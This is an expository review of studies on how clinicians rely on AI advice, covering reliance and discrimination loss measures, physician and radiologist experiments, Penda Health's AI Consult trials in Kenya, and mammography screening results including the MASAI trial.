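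*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) compared ratings with behaviour in an experiment with 105 physicians. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, so they could have discovered that the labels were meaningless. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

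| | Drug works, "high" label | Drug works, "low" label | Drug useless, "high" label | Drug useless, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Effectiveness as physicians judged it (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians followed the labels when choosing whom to treat, and at the end they still believed the drug worked better for "high" patients. When the drug worked, their choices led to about five fewer recoveries among the 30 "low" patients than among the 30 "high" ones.

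After the first experiment, the physicians rated the reliability of the classification at 3.65 out of 5, above neutral, although the labels carried no information. Physicians who gave higher ratings did not treat the two groups more differently than those who gave lower ratings. A questionnaire would therefore not have identified the physicians whom the labels misled most, although a study of this size could miss a weak correlation between ratings and behavior.

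The experiments probably exaggerate how far physicians would follow wrong labels in practice. The physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so following the label was reasonable at first. The problem may not be specific to AI. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made the same mistake with a classification that was not presented as an AI's. Part of the explanation may be that people who rarely treat "low" patients see little evidence that the drug works for those patients.

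### The objection to judging by hindsight

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition depends on something the operator cannot know when deciding. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases of a certain kind, and a physician is right in 70%. The physician does well to follow the AI in all of them, but the usual definition counts each case where the AI is wrong as over-reliance.

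The definition can also produce contradictory diagnoses. A team that beats the human alone but not the AI alone would have done better by always following the AI, which suggests under-reliance. Yet researchers often find that most of such a team's loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests over-reliance. The operator in the example seems to follow the AI too little, because his team scores 88.6% against the AI's 90%, but he also seems to follow it too much, because he accepts 50% of wrong advice and rejects only 30% of right advice.

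Guo and colleagues conclude that the usual definition mixes two abilities, knowing how often to follow the AI and knowing in which cases to follow it.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

To separate these abilities, Guo and colleagues treat each decision as a choice between the operator's own first answer and the AI's. They then define the following quantities:

- The **reliance level** is how often the operator chooses the AI's answer when it differs from his own:

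$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final decision} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{first answer})$$

- The **rational baseline** is the best score available to someone who must always choose the same partner. It equals the score that a team must beat to show synergy:

$$R_{\varnothing} = \max(S_{\text{human}},\, S_{\text{AI}})$$

- The **rational benchmark**, *R*, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each partner is right in cases like it, and chooses accordingly. This person makes perfect use of the information but cannot foresee the outcome.
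- The **available gain** is the difference between the two, Δ = *R* − *R*<sub>∅</sub>.

One more score is needed to split the team's shortfall in two. *R<sup>m</sup>* is what the ideal decision-maker would achieve if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real operator does, while still choosing the best cases in which to do so. Then

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - S_{\text{team}}}{\Delta}$$

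*Reliance loss* is the share of the available gain lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* is the share lost by following it in the wrong cases. A departure from the ideal reliance level therefore counts only as far as it lowers the score. In the experiment with the useless drug, for example, the labels changed whom the physicians treated but not how many patients recovered, so a score based on recoveries alone would show no loss.

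### A worked example

Suppose the decision is again whether to refer a patient to a specialist. Each of the 26 disagreements concerns either a routine patient or a patient with several illnesses, and the operator can easily tell the two kinds of patient apart.

| Disagreements per 100 cases | AI right | Human right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine patients | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Patients with several illnesses | 2 | 6 | 8 |

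The best rule is to follow the AI for routine patients and the human for patients with several illnesses. Adding the 72 cases in which both are right gives *R* = 72 + 16 + 6 = 94%. The baseline is the AI's 90%, so the available gain is 4 points.

The best rule follows the AI in 18 of the 26 disagreements, an ideal reliance level of 0.69. The operator follows it in 12.6 + 4 = 16.6 of them, a level of 0.64, so he relies on the AI slightly too little. An ideal decision-maker with the same limit would have to reject the AI's answer for 1.4 routine patients. Each rejection costs (16 − 2)/18, or about 0.78 right answers, so

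$$R^m = 94 - 1.4 \times 0.78 \approx 92.9$$

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{94 - 92.9}{4} \approx 0.27, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{92.9 - 88.6}{4} \approx 1.08$$

The losses add up to more than 1 because the team falls below the baseline. Most of the shortfall comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, so advising the operator to trust it a little more would achieve almost nothing. He rejects the AI's answer in 9.4 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 5.4 of those. If he accepted 1.4 of the rejected answers at random, he would reach the ideal reliance level but gain only about 0.2 right answers per 100 cases.

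The example also shows the problem with judging reliance in hindsight. Even the best rule accepts 2 of the 8 wrong answers and rejects 2 of the 18 right ones. By the usual measures, a decision-maker who followed it would have 25% over-reliance and 11% under-reliance, despite having no better option.

### What the reanalysis of three experiments showed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In each case it changed the interpretation of the results.

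In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different amounts of help from an AI. They did better with more help, but worse than the AI alone in every condition. The rational benchmark was barely higher than the AI's own score, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. An experiment like this therefore can't show whether an interface helps people and AI complement each other. Evaluators can avoid this problem by estimating the available gain in a pilot.

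The second experiment, from 2021, used multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. The teams beat both baselines but achieved only a small part of the available gain. Explanations of the AI's answers brought no further improvement, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but the reliance loss was very small, and nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss.

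In the third, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, while others made their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them judge when to rely on the AI.

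These results depend on how well the researchers could estimate the benchmark. If every case is unique, they cannot tell from the data how often each partner is right in similar cases. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treated the observed outcomes as if the ideal decision-maker knew them, which partly reintroduces hindsight. In the worked example, perfect foresight would raise the benchmark from 94% to 98% and double the available gain. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which gives a lower estimate of the benchmark, and reached the same conclusions.

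The framework also assumes that the final decision is one of the two answers. It doesn't suit a forecast of next month's sales, where an operator can settle on a number in between, or a conversation that leads to an answer nobody had at first.

### Physicians and cited sources

Many medical language models now cite sources so that users can check the answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations help physicians tell good advice from bad. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin diseases. After each answer, they saw the model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own.

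Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Their use of the advice depended strongly on whether they thought at least one passage supported it.

| | A passage seemed to support the advice | No passage did | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted by physicians who had been wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
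| Wrong advice rejected by physicians who had been right | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

When the model was wrong but a passage seemed to support it, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

The study's title refers to false reliance, but its counts also show that physicians used the model too little. They kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where the model was right, and gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one in only 17. By these counts, the model alone was right in 644 of 736 cases (87.5%), so the physicians achieved augmentation but not synergy. Even when no passage seemed supportive, the model was right in 50 disagreements and the physician in 25. Someone who knew only the support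 ratings would therefore have done best by always following the model. The physicians followed it in 127 of the 219 disagreements in which one of them was right. They also knew the details of the question, so the ideal rate of following the model is probably below 100%. Which problem matters more depends on whether introducing an error does more harm than failing to correct one.

The link between citations and false reliance is less certain than it appears from the percentages. It is based on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control how supportive the passages were. Physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more inclined to read the passages as supportive. The study also had no group that simply reconsidered its answers, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone.

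### How radiologists weigh an AI's predictions

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives a more detailed picture of how professionals combine advice with their own judgement. Its 227 radiologists stated the probability of each finding, which shows how far the AI moved them even when their decision stayed the same. With the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the ground truth, the combined opinion of five specialists. (The small gains that Khosravi and Huo found in two of the designs come from a different scoring rule, which squares the errors.)

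Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and got worse when it was unsure. They also improved when they had been unsure themselves and got worse when they had been confident that a finding was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence by the rules of probability. They worked with odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

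$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = b \times (\text{evidence from the AI}) + d \times \log(\text{odds without AI})$$

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* both equal 1. For the radiologists, *b* was estimated at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight.

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by 10. The ideal reader arrives at odds of 2.5, or a probability of 71%. A radiologist who uses the estimated weights arrives at about 35%.

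The harm comes from radiologists also treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same image. For example, a radiologist may notice a faint shadow and judge it harmless. If the AI then reports a 30% probability of disease because of the same shadow, she has learned little, but she raises her estimate anyway. Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself make anyone's estimates worse, because moving an estimate slightly in the right direction still improves it.

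Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by the effect this second error should have. The last column shows how the AI changed the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the ground truth.

| Predicted effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Change in the gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A step in the right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 |
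| A step in the right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| A step in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 |

The three changes almost exactly cancel out when weighted by their shares. This explanation fits the data better than the alternatives the researchers tried, although they did not preregister this part of the analysis. It describes the average radiologist, but individuals differed, and about 48% improved with the AI.

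### Choosing a remedy and testing it

Each diagnosis suggests a different change. The evaluator should randomly assign the change and check both the measure the change targets and the team's accuracy, because reducing one loss can increase the other.

| Diagnosis | Change to try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| High reliance loss | Tell operators how accurate the AI is, and how accurate they are | The reliance level moves towards the ideal and reliance loss falls |
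| High discrimination loss | Change the interface to show in which cases the AI tends to fail | Operators reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice |
| Small available gain, or advice that makes operators worse | Divide the cases between operators and the AI | The new arrangement beats the team and both baselines on the same mix of cases |

It is hard to predict which loss will fall when operators are given information about accuracy. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw the AI's overall accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw highlighted words, but a lower discrimination loss. Discrimination loss may arise because operators misjudge the AI or because they misjudge themselves. An evaluator can separate these causes by showing one group the AI's accuracy for each type of case, a second group their own accuracy, and a third group both. Vinas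 and colleagues suspect that the physicians who followed meaningless labels would have paid more attention to the recoveries if the AI had been described as experimental. A trial could vary the description and also show some physicians a running count of recoveries under each label.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found mixed results for interface changes. Second opinions helped, as did *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept advice. Showing the AI's uncertainty or the features behind its answer had no clear effect. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment on citations that separately varies whether the advice is right and whether the cited passages prove it, merely match the topic, contradict it or are missing. This would show whether apparent support causes false reliance.

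Measuring false reliance takes many decisions, because it can be observed only when an operator who was initially right receives wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues obtained 48 such cases from 736 decisions, so at that rate 200 cases would take about 3,100 decisions. Deliberately adding wrong advice would reduce the number of decisions needed but, like adding positive cases, could change how much operators trust the model.

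**Division of cases.** Agarwal and colleagues calculated from their data who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time and the cost of a missed finding. For one common finding, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. Even if misses are extremely costly, radiologists should take part in only about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. This result goes further than Rajpurkar's proposal to show the prediction to clinicians who are unsure. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help.

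This division has so far only been calculated, and radiologists may read cases differently if they know they receive only the ones the AI found difficult. A hospital testing it could also try having the radiologist report a probability first and using a formula to combine it with the AI's. In the experiment's data, an ideal combination reached an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, but radiologists might change what they report if they knew a formula would adjust it.

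### A proposal for measuring readiness

A single experiment shows how operators use advice at one time, but an organisation also wants to know when new users are ready to work with a model. Lee proposes measuring this *team readiness* from the records that software keeps during use. For each case, the log would contain the first answer, the AI's output, the final decision, the operator's stated confidence and the times of each step. Combined with the ground truth, it would yield four groups of measures:

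| Group | Examples | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Gain over human alone and AI alone; errors made although one partner was right | Change which cases go to whom |
| Reliance | Wrong advice accepted; right answers changed to wrong ones; time taken to override | Practise on cases where the AI fails |
| Safety | Serious errors narrowly avoided; decisions reversed later; cases not passed to a senior colleague as the rules require | Require a second check for risky cases |
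| Learning | Gap between confidence and correctness; whether good habits last and carry over to a new model | Repeat or extend the training |

The proposal's main advantage is that it links each measure to an action and follows operators over time. For example, if a clinic's new staff still accept as much wrong advice in their fourth week as in their first, the training has not worked. When the ground truth arrives late or costs too much to obtain, Lee suggests checking a sample of cases or tracking substitutes such as the rate of disagreement.

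Some of the formulas need changes before anyone uses them to certify operators. Lee's *reliance slope* is the share of right advice that the final decision matches minus the share of wrong advice that it matches, and a higher slope is supposed to mean better judgement. In the 90/80 example, the operator's slope is 94% − 60% = 34 points. A second operator who never looked at the AI would match 72 of its 90 right answers and 2 of its 10 wrong ones, for a slope of 80% − 20% = 60 points. The second operator would rank higher, although his accuracy is 80% and the first operator's is 88.6%. Counting only cases where the operator's own answer differs from the AI's corrects the ranking, giving the first operator 70% − 50% = 20 points and the second zero.

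The measure of harm from AI has a similar flaw, because it counts every right answer that becomes wrong after the operator sees the advice, even when the advice was right. The counts in the study by Chanda and colleagues imply that the model had given the right answer in six of the 23 such changes. Lee's measure of avoidable errors also relies on hindsight, since it compares the team with someone who always picks the right partner. Lee describes that comparison as an upper limit rather than a target.

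The proposal includes no data from users and sets no threshold for readiness. Lee presents it as a starting point and leaves open which measures carry over between fields. To set a threshold, researchers would have to show that operators who meet it during training later make better decisions at work.

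## Results in live service: primary care in Kenya and breast screening

AI Consult, the tool at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, has been tested several times in live service. Decisions were rated better with the tool, but patients' health did not clearly improve. Live tests of software for reading screening mammograms have had more varied results.

### The first rollout of AI Consult

In February 2024, Penda introduced an early version of AI Consult that gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases, rated 85 of the answers four or five out of five and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda therefore rebuilt it to run automatically and show coloured alerts.

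From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics had the new version. The study covers nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. The software ran silently for the second group, so Penda could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits involved the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits on five-point scales. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

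| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in March and April | Visits per error prevented, March and April |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. A 13% relative reduction that prevents one treatment error in every 14 visits means the error rate fell from about 57% to 49%. By the raters' standard, about half of the visits with the tool still contained a treatment error.

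Getting clinicians to use the tool took a lot of work, and the first month's results were weak. At the start, clinicians with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the software slowed down when many people used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, too late for advice to help.

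Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda appointed an experienced user at each clinic to coach colleagues, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. Because the faster software and the coaching reached the whole group with the tool at around the same time, the study cannot show how much each contributed.

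Another weakness of the ratings is that the physicians saw only the written record. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who had always asked about earlier illnesses, but now typed the answers, would score better without caring for patients any differently. This may partly explain why history-taking improved most, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fall in treatment errors. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa was 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

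Patients reported no clear difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. Korom and colleagues also found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients may expect an antibiotic and look for one elsewhere if a careful clinician refuses, so counting further visits as a bad outcome can penalize good decisions.

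### The randomised trial

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended, and enrolled patients until 16 July. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). They saw 9,691 enrolled patients at 16 clinics, and the main analysis included 9,347.

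The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered harm or a safety lapse such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in called patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians reviewed each possible failure.

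Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this means about 23% fewer failures. The interval runs from 45% fewer to 8% more, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

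### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw percentages slightly favour the group without the tool, while the adjusted ratio favours the tool. This can happen when the two groups' patients are distributed differently across clinics, as they were here. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

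An example with invented numbers shows the effect:

| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 100 of 2,000 (5.0%) | 120 of 3,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 130 of 5,000 (2.6%) | 136 of 5,000 (2.7%) |

In each clinic, the tool cuts failures by a fifth. The combined failure rate is still higher with the tool because most patients in that group attended Clinic B, where failures are more common with or without the tool. Comparing patients within each clinic avoids this distortion.

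The trial's statistical model similarly allows each clinic and each officer a different underlying failure rate, so differences between officers could also have contributed to the reversal. The adjusted result deserves more weight than the raw one because it comes from the trial's main analysis and corrects for a clear imbalance. But there were only 196 failures among 103 officers, an average of fewer than two each, which is little information for estimating how the officers differ.

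The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16. The model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, so this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be. Future trials could reduce the imbalance by assigning officers separately within each clinic, as Penda did in the rollout.

### What the trial could have detected

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That would be a remarkable effect for a tool that only gives advice. Suppose instead that it prevents a fifth of failures, which lowers the rate from 2.0% to 1.6%. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, with the trial's planned design effect of 1.5, the number of patients needed is

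$$n = 1.5 \times 2 \times \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02\times 0.98 + 0.016\times 0.984)}{(0.02-0.016)^2} \approx 52{,}000$$

With about 9,300 patients, the trial had only about a 22% chance of detecting such an effect. It was too small mainly because a realistic benefit is much smaller than halving the failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the control group's rate of 2.0% is exactly what they had assumed.

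Studying rarer outcomes would require even larger trials. Seventeen patients without the tool and 14 with it went to hospital or died, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients.

The 14-day window further reduces the benefit that a trial can detect. Many primary care patients have infections that clear up within two weeks whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Treating high blood pressure matters a great deal, but it prevents strokes that would occur years later. The patients most likely to show a benefit within 14 days are those with an acute illness that gets worse without the right treatment, and they may be a small minority.

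Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how much smaller the effect on patient outcomes is than the effect on errors. In the rollout, the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. The trial's estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If both central estimates were right, clinicians would have to avoid about 14 treatment errors to prevent one treatment failure within two weeks.

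Carry-over may also have hidden part of the effect. The trial took place in the same network as the rollout, so unless all the officers stayed in their earlier groups, some officers in the group without the tool had been using it only days before. Anything they had learned from it would have made the two groups more alike.

### Better notes, but few clear changes in treatment

Experts also rated the records of 2,000 visits in the trial. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and the treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). Agweyu and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the tool improved care.

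The results for particular conditions are less encouraging. The groups did not clearly differ in how often officers used antibiotics correctly for patients with fever, prescribed malaria drugs wrongly, started treatment for high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involve few patients and could miss a real improvement. The ratings could also exaggerate an improvement, because the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so a reviewer may be rating the model's text as well as the officer's judgement.

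Spending on antibiotics, a measure that did not depend on anyone's rating, was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, after adjustment. Officers prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often in both groups, so they may have chosen cheaper ones. Running the model cost $0.04 per patient, excluding other costs such as maintaining the software and training the staff.

### What happened after 1,000 red alerts

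The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, together about 92%. It rated the advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The panel then judged whether the clinician had been justified in following or not following the advice.

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Choices the experts found unjustified |
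|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 15 (8%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 487 (85%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 214 (92%) |
| All | 1,000 | 716 (72%) |

In 701 of the 716 unjustified choices, the clinician had left out some or all of the model's advice. The main loss therefore came from how clinicians used the advice. In about 70% of cases, the experts thought the clinician should have made more use of it. A more accurate model could have improved only the small share of alerts with poor advice.

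The figures probably overstate how often clinicians were wrong. The experts worked from records, and in the Nigerian study, physicians who had met the patients saw much less benefit in the model's advice than physicians who had only read the notes. A clinician in the Penda rollout complained that the tool flagged injections in red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting up everything. Clinicians who followed only part of the advice may also have adopted the most important part. The panel did not estimate how much the patients' health suffered, so the review cannot show how many treatment failures following all of the advice would have prevented.

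Clinicians might not follow advice because they disagree with it, have no time, lack the medicine or have a patient who refuses the test. The alert counts do not distinguish these reasons. Penda could ask clinicians to select a reason whenever they dismiss a red alert, which would show whether to change the alerts, the staffing or the stock of medicines.

Coaching may also affect how officers use the tool. The rollout included coaching, and unresolved alerts fell by about half during it, whereas the trial added no incentives to use the tool. A trial that gave all officers AI Consult but randomly assigned the coaching could show whether coaching leads them to follow more of the tool's good advice, and whether they also follow more of its bad advice.

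### Older detection software for mammograms

Breast screening has a longer record. *Computer-aided detection* is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved it in 1998, after promising studies on test sets of mammograms. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms in 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

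*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the study of 19 radiologists described earlier, shows how a test set could make such software look useful. Seventeen of the radiologists found more cancers with the software, but all 19 also recalled more women without cancer. The software marked at least one spot in 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases.

About a quarter of the cases in that test were cancers, whereas screening finds about five per 1,000 women. If the software marked healthy women at the same rate as in the test, it would mark about 816 of the 995 without cancer. Even if it also marked all five cancers, that would be roughly 160 false marks for every cancer, which could easily produce the "cry wolf" effect.

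In 2007, Fenton, Taplin, Carney and colleagues published the first large study of everyday use, which examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which had started using the software. Those seven found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the change and 4.20 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* (2007) reported that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Across all the facilities, the area under the curve was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it.

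According to the National Cancer Institute, the researchers estimated that for each additional cancer found with the software, 156 women had a needless recall and 14 had a needless biopsy. That estimate is very uncertain, because the software may have found no additional cancers. The study covered the first years of use, when radiologists were still getting used to the software's marks.

A larger study of later mammograms found less harm but still no benefit. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) covered the 625,000 examinations mentioned earlier. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, according to *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic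 Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* notes that the software was associated with more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts.

Neither study assigned the software at random, so facilities that bought it may have differed from the others. However, some radiologists worked both at sites with the software and at sites without it, and their sensitivity was lower with it (MDedge's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*). Differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain that result, although differences between the sites' patients could.

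The same kind of software, which had not improved the work of a single American radiologist, did better in England as a substitute for a second reader. Two people read each mammogram there, and a randomised trial of 31,057 women tested whether one reader with the software could match them (*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008)). The single reader's performance was comparable, according to Yee in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*.

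### The Swedish trial of modern AI

The MASAI trial tested a newer AI system in that second role. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading of each examination by two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

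In the AI group, each examination went through four steps:

1. The AI gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots. These marks stayed hidden at first, and the radiologists had instructions to display them only at the end of the reading.
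4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman, and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported this rate in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines results from both papers.

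| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women without cancer recalled | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

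AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9 to 51) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, it had also found more cancers (6.1 per 1,000, against 5.1 without AI), but that difference could have been due to chance (*Augmentation or erosion?*).

The result for interval cancers is weaker. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. It did show non-inferiority, which the researchers had defined in advance as ruling out a 20% increase, but only narrowly.

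The higher sensitivity therefore needs careful reading. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Adding the cancers found at screening gives 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the groups nearly equal numbers of women with cancer. Chance may explain some of the 65 extra cases, and undiscovered tumours in the control group may explain others. Some may also be due to overdiagnosis, the detection of growths that would never have caused trouble.

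The extra cases raise sensitivity whichever explanation is right. If the AI had added 65 cancers to the 262 found by standard reading and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 327/420, or 77.9%. More than half of the 6.7-point gain could therefore have come from the extra detections alone.

Hernström and colleagues have evidence that most of the extra cancers were clinically important. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Each group had three low-grade ductal carcinomas in situ, the type most likely to be harmless. The next screening rounds should help settle the question, because women in the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers later if the AI found dangerous ones earlier.

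### What separates the good result from the disappointing ones

AI Consult and the American detection software gave advice to people who still did the whole task, so the tools could help only if those people noticed good advice and acted on it. In MASAI, the risk score also determined how many radiologists read each examination. Most of the reduction in readings came from that rule, whether or not the AI's advice changed any radiologist's judgment.

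The Swedish radiologists often overruled the AI. They had instructions to recall every woman in the 1% at highest risk, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI flagged this way. Hernström and colleagues see this as one reason false alarms did not increase. At Penda, by contrast, experts thought most departures from the AI's advice were mistakes. A low rate of following advice is not a fault in itself, so an evaluator needs to know what happened when people rejected it. In MASAI, that would mean counting how many flagged women had an interval cancer after not being recalled.

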